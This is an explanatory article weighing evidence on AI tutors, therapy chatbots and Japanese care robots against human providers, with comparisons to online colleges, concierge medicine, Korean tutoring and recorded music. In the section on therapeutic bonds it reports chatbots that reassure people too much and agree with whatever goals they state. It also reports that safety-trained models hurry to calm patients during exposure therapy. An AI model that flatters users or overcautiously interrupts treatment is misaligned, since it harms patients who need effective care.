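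In 2023, a tutoring expert predicted that AI could transform learning for motivated children but would be "mere meh" for the unmotivated, according to Education Next's *11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*. The results so far mostly fit that prediction. Human tutoring programmes that work depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged", according to a research brief quoted by SCALE Initiative.

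Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, studied the effect of adding human tutors to an automated one. In the autumn, 635 pupils at an American middle school practised maths on an adaptive program. In the spring, university students joined them by video twice a week as tutors. The tutors approached the weaker half of the pupils, spending about seven and a half minutes with each per session, and helped the stronger half when asked.

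Compared with the autumn, pupils spent 25 per cent more time on the maths, became proficient in 36 per cent more skills and improved 61 per cent more on a standard test. The weakest pupils seemed to benefit most from tutors who approached them, though that result could be chance (p = 0.065). Because every pupil got a tutor at the same time, other changes between the two terms may explain some of the improvement. But the results suggest that a few minutes of human attention can make software much more useful, if the human helps with the maths and the pupils are already using the program.

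Gurung and colleagues also describe a year-long randomised trial in which each tutor had four pupils and taught two of them each day while the other two used software. Scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, close to the 0.26 in a separate trial where pupils had a human tutor every day. Replacing half of the human tutoring saved only about 30 per cent of the cost, so the hybrid would still cost far more than a software licence. But it may be a more realistic way for public schools to keep human tutoring than paying for a tutor every day.

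Hybrids of AI and human tutoring would cost less if the adult didn't need to be an expert. But one analysis cited by Gurung and colleagues found that tutoring produced average gains of 0.59 standard deviations when certified teachers did it and 0.21 when non-professionals did. Those tutors did the explaining themselves, so the difference might shrink when AI does part of it. None of these trials compared a teacher with a cheaper helper when both had the same AI tutor.

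The evidence also suggests that the pupils who most need a human teacher may not be the ones whose parents can pay for one. A keen teenager might learn nearly as much from AI as from a $75 tutor, while a struggling ten-year-old left alone with AI might learn almost nothing. If access to human tutors depends on income, a teenager from a rich family could get a tutor who adds little, while the ten-year-old could get only a $15 AI licence.

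AI tutors will probably get better at holding children's attention. The trials in Turkey and Tennessee, which began in 2023 and 2024, used text chatbots. A tutor that speaks, watches a pupil work and starts the conversation itself might reach children who ignored Khanmigo. If it did, schools would need fewer adults to keep pupils working. But making the tutor more intelligent may not be enough, since most pupils in Tennessee rarely tested the limits of the one they had.

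No trial has measured what happens to children who spend years without a teacher. In the school trials, AI filled a small part of a day run by teachers. Even in the second year in Tennessee, pupils practised for only about 11 hours, roughly 1 per cent of a 1,000-hour school year. The children had already learned from adults how to sit through a lesson, read a question and try again after a mistake, and nobody knows whether a child could learn these habits from software. The trials also can't show whether children would keep coming to a school with no teachers, or who would notice if a child stopped eating lunch.

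## Do AI therapy and care machines do what human carers do?

Therapy is harder to test than tutoring because it has no exam, so researchers mostly ask patients to rate their own symptoms. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better two months later whatever they did. A trial's result therefore depends heavily on what the comparison group received.

### Better than a waiting list

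The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States had trained to give therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's social networks to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave participants either Therabot or a place on a waiting list. People with Therabot used it for about six hours on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

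Chatbot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, anxiety by 31 per cent and eating disorder symptoms by 19 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. The last measurement came after eight weeks. Users improved more than people on the waiting list, but these percentages include any improvement that would have happened without a chatbot.

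A chatbot that does better than a waiting list isn't necessarily as good as a therapist. People on a waiting list get nothing, so a chatbot will do better if it offers anything useful, even advice they could have read in a book. In a Swedish trial reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), adults with social anxiety were given a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and gradually face what they fear. Some also received weekly written feedback on their exercises from a human or an AI. Participants started with an average score of about 40 on a 0-to-68 questionnaire, where higher scores mean more anxiety.

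| Group | Average score after nine weeks |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | 40.0 |
| Online course alone | 24.4 |
| Online course with feedback from a human or an AI | 26.2 |

People who took the course on their own improved about as much as those who got feedback. A chatbot could therefore have easily outperformed this waiting list without helping people more than a good self-help course does. But only 20 of the 44 people who worked on their own answered the final questionnaire, and those who gave up may have done worse.

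A waiting list is still the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, says that nothing replaces in-person care, but he also says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who saw 25 clients a week, for 12 sessions each, would take about 16 years to treat 1,600 people.

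Across many trials, the benefits look smaller than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials, 14 of which had a high risk of bias. On average, generative AI reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations, though a stricter analysis couldn't rule out zero, and it had no significant effect on anxiety. Another review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger effect on depression, 0.40 standard deviations, but almost none on anxiety. The smallest improvement in depression that matters to patients is about 0.24 standard deviations, according to earlier research used to design the trial in *Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Treatment for Major Depression* (Riper, Kleiboer and colleagues, 2026).

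The benefits may also fade. Few trials have followed patients for more than three months, and *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three months.

### Chatbots against human therapists

Hlynsson and colleagues also compared AI feedback with human feedback. A psychologist checked each message that the AI drafted before sending it, and never changed any. Thirteen therapists, ten of them psychology students in their final semester, gave the human feedback. At the end, anxiety scores were an estimated 1.15 points higher with AI feedback, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.62 points lower to 5.91 points higher.

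That range extends past the researchers' limit of 3.32 points, so they couldn't show that AI feedback was no worse than human feedback. The trial ended early, with 263 participants instead of the planned 480, and 80 of the 176 people assigned to feedback gave no final score. Even a clearer result would have been hard to interpret, because if weekly feedback adds little to the course, patients will do equally well with either kind, even when one is much better.

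Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, randomly assigned 90 young adults in China, nearly all of them students, to a chatbot, a human counsellor or no treatment. Participants in both treatment groups had two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks and were told they were talking to an AI. The counsellors were undergraduates with three months of training.

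On a 21-point anxiety scale, scores fell by 3.57 points with a human counsellor and 1.94 points with the chatbot. The smallest fall that patients are likely to find meaningful is about 3 or 4 points. The chatbot's users improved in the first two weeks but not afterwards. When the researchers counted all 90 participants, neither group did significantly better than people with no treatment, but the human group did when they left out the three who had dropped out. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2024, so a current model might do better. The counsellors might also have done better if they hadn't been imitating an AI.

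In the largest of these trials, AI reduced anxiety more than a human-led treatment did. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) describes the trial, led by the psychologist Anat Shoshani, in which 995 distressed university students used a chatbot from the company Kai.ai, attended group therapy or joined a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.17 points lower with the chatbot than with group therapy, while depression was similar, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. But anxiety was also 2.15 points lower with the chatbot than on the waiting list, so group therapy hardly reduced anxiety compared with waiting.

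*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports a very similar trial, perhaps the same one. Among participants who began with clinical levels of anxiety, anxiety had fallen below those levels by the end for 56.5 per cent of those using AI and 10.4 per cent of those in group therapy. The AI group was still ahead at a follow-up. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, so an independent team should repeat the comparison with a treatment known to reduce anxiety.

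None of these trials compared a chatbot with weekly private sessions with an experienced therapist, which is what people paying a premium for human care would be buying. An earlier trial, described in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, also used group treatment as its comparison. It found four weeks with the chatbot Woebot no worse for depression than a CBT group led by a clinician.

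Some researchers have compared AI with licensed therapists by rating their sessions. In Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, 227 people had a live session with an ordinary AI model, a model with added clinical reasoning software or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Limbic, which makes the software, reports that its system matched and exceeded the highest levels of human performance. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study, which rated chatbots on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbots showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the person. These ratings measure how well a session follows good practice, but they can't show whether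 the patient is doing better months later.

### Can people form a bond with software?

Psychologists call the working relationship between therapist and patient the therapeutic alliance. It consists of an emotional bond and agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks for reaching them. Researchers measure it with questionnaires such as the Working Alliance Inventory, in which patients rate statements about the relationship, usually from 1 to 5. Patients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more.

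Many people report a therapeutic alliance with software. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression within five days of their installing the chatbot Wysa. On average, they rated the alliance 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. Scores were higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked Wysa had probably stopped using it. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) compared Woebot users' scores with published scores for human therapy and concluded that the users' bonds with Woebot were at a human level. Both teams included employees of the companies behind the chatbots. Therabot's users also reported an alliance similar to that with a human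 therapist.

These scores record how the patient feels about the relationship, so a chatbot could score well by being agreeable. Because agreement on goals counts towards the score, a chatbot that accepts whatever the user wants may score higher than a therapist who questions it. For example, a man who is afraid of meetings may want help writing an excuse to miss one, while a CBT therapist would encourage him to attend. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) cites a comparison in which licensed therapists asked further questions to get people to say more, while general-purpose chatbots reassured them too much and gave advice too soon.

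Training a model to be safe in general could add to this problem. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. A model that hurried to calm the patient would interrupt the part of the treatment that is supposed to help.

It is also unclear how much the alliance contributes to recovery in digital therapy. In the Kai.ai trial, students who reported a stronger alliance improved more, but they may have liked the chatbot because they were getting better. Hlynsson and colleagues tested which came first and found that a stronger alliance predicted lower anxiety later, but not the reverse. But the effect was tiny. One more point on the alliance questionnaire predicted anxiety 0.11 points lower on the 68-point scale, and the researchers say the result would not be statistically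 significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

The same trial found no significant difference in therapeutic alliance between people who received human feedback and those who received AI feedback, regardless of which they believed they had received. This is evidence against the idea that the bond with clients will protect therapists' fees, at least in therapy by written message. None of these studies measured a relationship nearly as long as two years of weekly sessions with the same therapist.

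### Safety and the patients left out

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians assessed 888 chatbot answers to medical questions. They judged 5 per cent of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13.5 per cent of GPT-4o's. The questions were about general medicine rather than therapy, and newer models have replaced the versions tested. The article also describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review listed 22 kinds of harm, but found that nobody knows how often chatbots harm users by inventing facts, showing bias or telling people what they want to hear.

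Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* mentions numerous reports of AI agents triggering or worsening symptoms of mental illness. These reports show that harm can happen, but to compare the risk with that of human therapy, we would need to know how many people use these agents and how many would have got worse anyway. Human therapy also has bad effects. In the Swedish trial, patients with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects from a list of 20, such as more anxiety or the return of painful memories. Patients with human feedback reported 3.7, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

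Humans supervised the AI in all the main trials. Clinicians monitored Therabot's replies, the Swedish psychologist read every message before it went out, and the Chinese researchers followed the chatbot's conversations and stepped in if a participant seemed at risk. Kai.ai has a human support team on call day and night, according to EurekAlert!, a site for research press releases. The safety results therefore apply to services that combine AI with human staff, and a company that copied the chatbot without the staff would be selling an untested service. Therabot's researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous in a mental health crisis without clinician oversight, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

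The trials also left out many of the patients who most need care. The Swedish team excluded people with severe depression, a significant risk of suicide or a suicide attempt in the previous three months. The Chinese team excluded anyone who had ever received a diagnosis of mental illness. The Kai.ai trial enrolled only students, and its chatbot did not help with post-traumatic stress disorder. Trials of human therapy often have similar exclusions, but therapists treat these patients every day. A payer who replaced therapists with a chatbot would be relying on results from people with milder problems.

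### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Caring for older people involves physical work that no chatbot can do, and Japan has tried using machines for it on a large scale. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a survey in 2017. About 26 per cent of them used at least one robot.

| Type of robot | Share of homes using it | What it does |
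|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | Detects that a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help |
| Transfer | 7.7% | Helps a worker move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair |
| Mobility | 5.3% | Helps residents move about, bathe and use the toilet |
| Communication | 2.8% | Offers comfort and interaction |

Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that can't find workers may be more likely to buy robots. The researchers therefore used differences in how many robots Japan's prefectures, its regional governments, planned to subsidise. These plans affected how many homes bought robots but had no apparent link to local staff shortages, so differences in staffing that followed the subsidies were probably due to the robots.

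By this method, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and nurses by 39 per cent. All of the increase came from people on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and receive fewer benefits. An average home had about 12 care workers on these contracts, and robots roughly doubled that number. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff, which matters because the job paid an average of only 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen.

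These estimates may exaggerate the gain in human care. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8 per cent more staff. The survey also counted workers rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time ones would appear to have added staff. In an earlier version of their study, Eggleston and colleagues found that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages, which they thought was consistent with an easier job. Residents may therefore have kept their human carers while the carers' jobs became less secure.

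*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed nursing homes over time and also found more staff in those that adopted robots. It reports that care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, and that homes with robots used restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. But mobility robots were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more by themselves, as Lee and colleagues note in a research brief.

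Japan's government sets prices, so a care home can't charge extra for human care or offer a discount for robots. It also requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Homes averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 residents per worker, so they could legally have cut these staff by about half. They had little reason to, because the robots of 2017 couldn't do the work. If the machines improve, we could see whether homes keep more staff than the law requires.

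### What each machine can replace

For mild depression or general distress, the evidence supports using a chatbot as a first step. A clinic could offer one immediately, check the patient's symptoms after a few weeks and send those who hadn't improved to a therapist. This is the triage Pugh described. It works only if therapists have room for the people the chatbot didn't help, and it becomes a two-tier system if only patients who can pay get to see a therapist.

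AI could also help therapists treat more people. A therapist on a course like the Swedish one spends about 20 minutes a week on feedback for each patient. If checking an AI draft took five minutes, a therapist with 20 hours a week for feedback could support 240 patients instead of 60. The trial was too small to show that clinics could safely drop the check. The psychologist never changed a message, but there were at most about 800 AI messages, and a perfect record over that many is compatible with a true error rate of around one in 270. At that rate, a therapist's 240 patients would receive almost one bad message a week between them.

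Combining software with human sessions can work as well as ordinary therapy, although it may not save money. Riper and colleagues assigned 835 patients with depression in nine European countries to either usual care, which was mostly face-to-face CBT, or a mix of therapy sessions and online modules. The mixed treatment was no worse at three, six or twelve months, and patients who received it were less likely to have major depression after a year. But total health care costs were not significantly lower. The trial recruited patients in 2015 and 2016, and its modules did not use AI. Modules that do might save more of a therapist's time.

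Using AI between sessions may also keep patients coming to therapy. Medical Device Network reported that patients who used it alongside human treatment attended 42 per cent more sessions and had a 25 per cent higher recovery rate than those with standard care. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) found that people who used a similar app without a therapist spent more time on it than on digital workbooks but improved no more. Limbic employees worked on both studies. The results would make sense if the app helped mainly by bringing patients back to a human.

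In elder care, lifting machines mostly help carers rather than replace them. The most common transfer robot in Japan was one that workers wear to protect their backs. In a 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, about 86 per cent agreed that these robots reduced physical strain. A machine could save labour where lifting a resident now takes two people, but someone would still have to dress and wash the resident afterwards, and home visits would still require a person to travel.

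Monitoring is easier to automate. Suppose night staff check 60 residents four times a night and each check takes three minutes, for a total of 12 hours of work. If sensors replaced the rounds and staff answered ten alarms at 15 minutes each, the work would take two and a half hours. The home could use the other nine and a half hours for care or cut them from the payroll. A sensor in a private house saves less, because it is useful only if somebody lives near enough to respond.

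The value of machine companionship is hard to judge because it depends on what the machine replaces. A talking device or robotic pet that fills an empty afternoon only has to be a little better than silence. But if a council counts it as a visit and sends a carer less often, the machine has to do everything the carer did, including noticing an empty fridge or a new limp. A lonely widow of 85 may enjoy talking to a machine every day and still need someone to notice these things. The therapy trials are a poor guide here because their participants were much younger, averaging about 20 in the Chinese trial and 41 in the Swedish one.

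## What happened in services that already had a cheap and a dear version?

Most trials of AI tutors and therapists last a few weeks or months, which is too short for schools, insurers and families to reorganise around the cheaper option. Other services have had much longer to adjust. American colleges have taught online since the 1990s, some American doctors have sold memberships for about 25 years, and recordings have competed with live musicians for more than a century. These markets show who ended up with the cheap version, how good it was, and what happened to the price of the expensive one.

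### The same lecture, live or online

*Is it Live or is it Internet?* (Figlio, Rush and Yin, 2011) compared live and online teaching at a large, selective American university. One instructor taught introductory microeconomics to about 1,600 students in a room with 190 seats, so most watched recordings. In spring 2007, 327 students let the researchers assign them at random to attend the lectures or watch them online, in return for a grade increase of half a letter. Both groups had the same instructor, website, exams and teaching assistants. Graduate students at the door kept the online group out of the lectures.

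The live group averaged 79.9 out of 100 on the exams and the online group 78.5, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for students' backgrounds and earlier grades, the gap grew to 2.5 points and was statistically significant. Watching online seemed to hurt some students much more than others.

| Group | Advantage of live lectures (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Students with above-average earlier grades | 1.2 |
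| Students with below-average earlier grades | 4.1 |
| Women | 1.8 |
| Men | 3.5 |
| Hispanic students | 11.3 |

The last figure rests on only about eight Hispanic students in the live group. The difference between weaker and stronger students could also be due to chance. Students in the live group attended fewer than half of the lectures on average, which probably made the benefit of attending look smaller than it was. However, a few may have borrowed a friend's login and had both versions.

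Figlio and his co-authors estimated that an online course of recorded lectures for 1,000 students would cost $135,000 in technical staff, camera work and exam administration, and would free up about one professor. Full professors earned enough for this to save money in only three of 31 broad fields. To save money, a university would usually have to replay the same lectures for years or cut the support that students in the experiment still had.

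### Online courses at a for-profit college

In 2013, about 1 per cent of students at selective universities took their whole degree online, compared with 54 per cent at large for-profit chains, according to *Can Online Learning Bend the Higher Education Cost Curve?* (Deming, Goldin and colleagues, 2015). Online students were older than other students, had less educated parents, and were more likely to be single parents and to work full-time.

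*Virtual classrooms* (Bettinger, Fox and colleagues, 2017) studied one of these for-profit colleges, using records of more than 230,000 students and 750 courses. The college taught every course both online and in person, with the same syllabus, textbook, tests and class size. Online, students and professors communicated through discussion boards, and standard videos replaced much of the lecturing.

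People who choose online courses differ from those who don't, so simply comparing their grades would be misleading. The researchers used the fact that each campus taught a given course in person in some terms but not in others. Having the in-person option mattered much more to a student who lived five miles away than to one who lived 100 miles away and would study online regardless. If nearby students' grades rose more than those of distant students when the campus offered a course in person, attending in person was probably the reason.

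By this method, taking a course online lowered a student's grade by 0.44 points on a four-point scale, roughly the difference between a B− and a C. Online students were also about 10 percentage points less likely to be enrolled a year later, when 69 per cent of students were enrolled on average. They did worse in later courses in the same subject too, which harsher marking online wouldn't explain, though it could explain the lower grade in the online course itself.

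Students with below-average earlier grades lost half a grade point or more, while Bettinger and colleagues detected no loss among those in the top 30 per cent. They couldn't test why, but they suggest that students may feel less watched online and that some have not learned to manage their own time. Both explanations could also apply to the many pupils in Tennessee who had Khanmigo, an AI tutor, available and ignored it.

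These results apply to people who could have taken the course in person. Someone who lived hours from a campus, or worked whenever classes met, may have had no other way to study, and for them a C in an online course could be better than no course.

### Who kept the savings?

Students at the for-profit college paid the same tuition online as in person, though they saved on travel. The college needed fewer classrooms, but it paid professors the same and had to run the online system.

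Elsewhere, online students did get a discount, though often a small one. Pennsylvania State University charged $13,466 for its online campus in 2013 and $17,332 for its main campus. Deming and colleagues compared campuses within each public institution across the country. Their estimate implies that a fully online campus would charge about 13 per cent less than one with no online students. They found no clear discount in the same comparison of private colleges, perhaps because many for-profit chains charged one price nationwide.

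Competition seems to have lowered prices more at online colleges than at in-person ones. In 2006 the American government dropped a rule that had kept online-only colleges out of the federal student aid system. Over the next seven years, the typical price of a year's full-time study fell by 34 per cent at private online colleges and by about 8 per cent at private colleges that taught mainly in person. At public four-year colleges with easy admission, it rose by 9 per cent. Cheap online degrees did not lower the price of these public colleges, although cuts in state funding were pushing that price up at the same time.

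Part of the lower price may reflect a less valuable degree. In an experiment with fictitious job applications, employers were 22 per cent less likely to call back applicants with a business degree from a mostly online for-profit college than similar applicants with one from a non-selective public college. Education Next's *A Silver Lining for Online Higher Education?* points out that employers may have doubted the teaching, the kind of student who enrols, or both.

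### Children who went to school online

More than 500,000 American pupils attended fully online public schools in 2021–22, mostly charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Families pay nothing for online or in-person public schools, so income doesn't directly decide who goes online. Although the online schools also employ human teachers, they provide the closest thing to a record of what happens when children spend years learning through a screen.

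In *As a Matter of Fact* (2023), Raymond, Woodworth and colleagues at CREDO, an education research centre at Stanford University, matched charter pupils with similar pupils in nearby public schools and compared their progress on state tests from 2015 to 2019. They counted a normal year's progress as 180 days of learning. Charter pupils as a whole were slightly ahead of their matches, but those in online charters fell 58 days behind in reading and 124 days behind in maths each year, which, taken literally, means they learned less than a third of a normal year's maths.

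Measuring the loss in "days of learning" makes it sound more precise than it is. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, calls the measure confusing and notes that matching can't account for everything that leads families to choose a charter school. For example, a child who has been bullied or ill may move online and would have struggled anywhere. But other researchers, using ordinary test scores, also found losses of 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations in online charters. The largest of these losses would cancel out the typical gain from intensive human tutoring.

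In *Virtual Charter Students Have Worse Labor Market Outcomes as Young Adults*, Yoo, Domina and colleagues (2023) followed about 800 pupils in Oregon who moved from ordinary schools to online charters at the start of high school. These pupils were poorer than their classmates, had lower test scores and had missed more school. The researchers compared them with pupils who had similar scores, attendance and family income, often from the same school.

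| Outcome | Online charter pupils compared with similar pupils |
|---|---|
| Finished high school | 13.9 percentage points less likely |
| Went to college | 8.4 percentage points less likely |
| Had a formal job at about 24 | 10.2 percentage points less likely |
| Earnings at about 24, among those with a job | 17% lower |

Yoo and colleagues call this evidence descriptive because an unobserved factor may have led these pupils both to leave school and to earn less. They calculate that such a factor would have to matter several times as much as family income to explain the results. Even if the schools caused only half of the gap, a free service would have done its pupils a lot of harm. Online charter pupils were also far more likely to change schools the following year, which suggests that many families were dissatisfied.

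### Where online teaching worked

Some online courses did no measurable harm. Deming and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a college statistics course in which students who learned mostly online did as well as those in ordinary classes, though the online group still met an instructor for about an hour a week.

In 2014, the Georgia Institute of Technology began offering its well-regarded master's degree in computer science online. The degree cost about $7,000, compared with about $45,000 for out-of-state students who attended in person. In *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, Goodman, Melkers and Pallais compared applicants whose college grades were just above and just below a cut-off that applicants didn't know about. Applicants above the cut-off were much more likely to get a place and enrol. Because those below it rarely enrolled in another degree instead, the programme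 mostly added students rather than taking them from campuses.

Quality also held up. When the university marked exams from one course without telling the markers which students were online, the online students did at least as well as those on campus. Most of the online students were employed, mid-career adults who already had a degree and had chosen a demanding subject. They were much more like the volunteers in StudentBench, who learned about as much from AI as from a human tutor, than like a 14-year-old who has been skipping school.

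The campus degree kept its price. Besides lectures, its students were paying for classmates, research and a few years in one place, and the online version offered little beyond the lectures.

### Paying for more of a doctor's time

In medicine, the expensive version came after the ordinary one. Concierge practices bill patients' insurance and also charge a membership fee, usually thousands of dollars a year and sometimes tens of thousands. In return, patients get longer visits, same-day or next-day appointments and often a doctor who answers the phone at night. A related model, direct primary care, doesn't bill insurance and often charges several hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Harvard Medical School. Both models depend on each doctor having fewer patients.

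The number of fee-based primary care practices in one national sample rose from 1,658 in 2018 to 3,036 in 2023, and the number of clinicians in them rose from 3,935 to 7,021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Fee-based primary care on the rise*. One of the researchers told Physicians Practice (2026) that the true numbers are probably higher.

Leive, David and Candon studied patients whose doctors offered concierge care and found that the income of a patient's neighbourhood predicted joining better than the patient's health did. Those who joined had fewer chronic conditions. Penn LDI reports that a year later their total health spending was more than 25 per cent higher than a comparison group's, and that they had more hospital care and more outpatient visits. The researchers found little sign that joining affected the risk of dying.

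Mortality is a crude measure of benefit for fairly healthy people over a few years. Members may have had less pain or worry, or valued a doctor who wasn't in a hurry. But insurers pay for much of the extra spending, so concierge care isn't purely a private purchase. People who could never afford the membership fee help to pay for that spending through their premiums.

### The patients who didn't follow

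*In rural Massachusetts, patients and physicians weigh trade-offs of concierge medicine*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes a patient named Andrews who already had to wait weeks to a month for an appointment. Her doctor then wrote to announce an "exciting change" that would limit the practice to members from September 2024. Patients who lose a doctor this way can struggle to find another. The Hospitalist's *Concierge Catch* puts the American shortage of primary care doctors at 17,637 in 2023 and reports that many people call one practice after another and find them full.

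Suppose a doctor with 2,000 patients keeps only the 500 who will pay. The other 1,500 need a new doctor, and if ten colleagues share them equally, each takes on 150. Barash (2025), in *Do New Patients Displace Existing Patients’ Treatment?*, estimated how much time new patients take from a doctor's existing patients in Norway, where officials assign some patients to doctors more or less at random. Each new patient took about three minutes a month from the existing patients combined. At that rate, 150 new patients would take seven and a half hours a month, or about 14 seconds from each of 2,000 existing patients.

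If American doctors responded the same way, existing patients would hardly notice. But Barash found a larger effect among doctors who had reached their stated capacity. In a town where every practice is full, the main loss falls on people who get no doctor at all. The average wait or visit length at ordinary practices wouldn't show this, because those averages exclude people without a doctor.

Defenders of concierge care think critics have cause and effect backwards. KevinMD's *Concierge medicine access* (2026) argues that poor conditions in ordinary practice created the fee-based models, and that restricting them would make more doctors leave medicine. If the doctor in the example would otherwise have retired, membership kept her available to 500 patients, and the other 1,500 would have lost her anyway. But if she would otherwise have stayed in ordinary practice, those 1,500 lost their doctor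 because she switched. Nobody has established how many doctors fall into each group, and the argument about patients left behind depends heavily on that number.

The expensive version is changing too, and people who pay more for human attention aren't guaranteed to keep getting as much of it. Physicians fell from 67.3 per cent of clinicians in concierge practices in 2018 to 59.7 per cent in 2023, according to Healthcare Economist's *The rise of concierge medicine* (2025). KevinMD reports that the number of practices with corporate affiliations grew by 576 per cent over the same period, and doubts that the returns investors expect are compatible with small patient lists and long visits.

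### Tutoring beside South Korea's schools

South Korea has free or heavily subsidised schools for everyone and a huge private tuition market, made up largely of after-hours academies called *hagwon*. In the government's survey for 2024, 80 per cent of pupils had some private tuition. Families earning at least 8 million won a month (very roughly $6,000) spent an average of 676,000 won a month per pupil, while those earning less than 3 million won spent 205,000.

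Rich families spent more than three times as much on tutoring each child, but the two groups spent similar shares of their income. A family earning exactly 3 million won and spending the average for its group would spend about 7 per cent of its income on each child, and a family earning 8 million about 8 per cent. By economists' definition, tutoring may barely be a luxury in South Korea. Poorer families buy less of it, and probably cheaper kinds, but few feel they can opt out, because university places depend on beating other applicants.

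South Korean governments have tried hard to limit private tutoring. A military government banned nearly all of it in 1980. Some families hired tutors secretly, and the Constitutional Court struck the ban down in 2000. Later, Seoul and several other regions made *hagwon* (private academies) close by a set hour, 10 p.m. in Seoul. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2016) compared regions that tightened their closing times with regions that didn't and found no significant fall in the time or money families spent on tutoring. Families used academies less but bought more one-to-one and online lessons.

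South Korea also tried a cheap substitute. In 2004 its public education broadcaster began putting free lectures for the university entrance exam online, which gave pupils in remote towns access to good teachers. The government later tied many exam questions to the broadcaster's materials. Yet families' spending on private tuition rose from about 20 trillion won in 2007 to 29 trillion in 2024, while the number of pupils fell by about a third. Even after adjusting for general inflation of nearly 50%, spending per pupil rose a great deal.

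The free lectures may have helped pupils who had no tutor, but pupils still had to compete for rank. Once every applicant has the same lectures, a family that wants an advantage has to buy something else. An excellent free AI tutor could have the same effect in countries with highly competitive admissions. Pupils would learn more, but their parents would be just as anxious to hire a human tutor.

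### Live and recorded music

Recorded music is the most complete example of a cheap version taking over. Before recordings, people who wanted to hear an orchestra had to live near one and buy a ticket. Now a month's access to nearly all the music ever recorded costs less than an ordinary worker in a rich country earns in an hour. Online charter pupils seem to have ended up worse off, but music listeners did not. Listening takes no effort, so a recording works as well for an unmotivated person as for a keen one.

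About 22,000 musicians who accompanied silent films in American cinemas lost that work within a few years of the first sound films in 1927. No premium market for live accompaniment replaced those jobs, because audiences had come for the film and a soundtrack served them just as well.

Concerts survived the spread of recorded music and grew more expensive. In *The Economics of Real Superstars*, Alan Krueger (2005) found that the average price of an American concert ticket rose 82 per cent between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose 17 per cent. Cost disease alone would be too slow to explain this rise. Krueger suggested that musicians had once kept tickets cheap to help sell records, and lost that reason when people began sharing music files for free. The gains went mainly to stars, with the top 1 per cent of performers increasing their share of concert revenue from 26 per cent in 1982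 to 56 per cent in 2003.

Live music thus became a small, expensive market with a few very well-paid performers, while nearly everyone, including people who go to concerts, listens to cheap recordings. Live performance disappeared where music was only a means to something else, but kept its price where people wanted to be there in person. Teaching includes both kinds of work. An adult revising for a driving theory test mostly wants to pass, whereas the parents of a six-year-old are also choosing who their child spends the day with.

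### What carries over to AI

Online courses mainly hurt students who were already struggling, and AI tutors have shown a similar pattern when pupils had to take the initiative. Sellers of AI services will probably also behave as colleges did with online courses. Colleges charged full price when they could, and prices fell substantially only when rivals entered the market. If a school board or insurer replaces people with AI under a long contract, the savings may never reach the families it serves.

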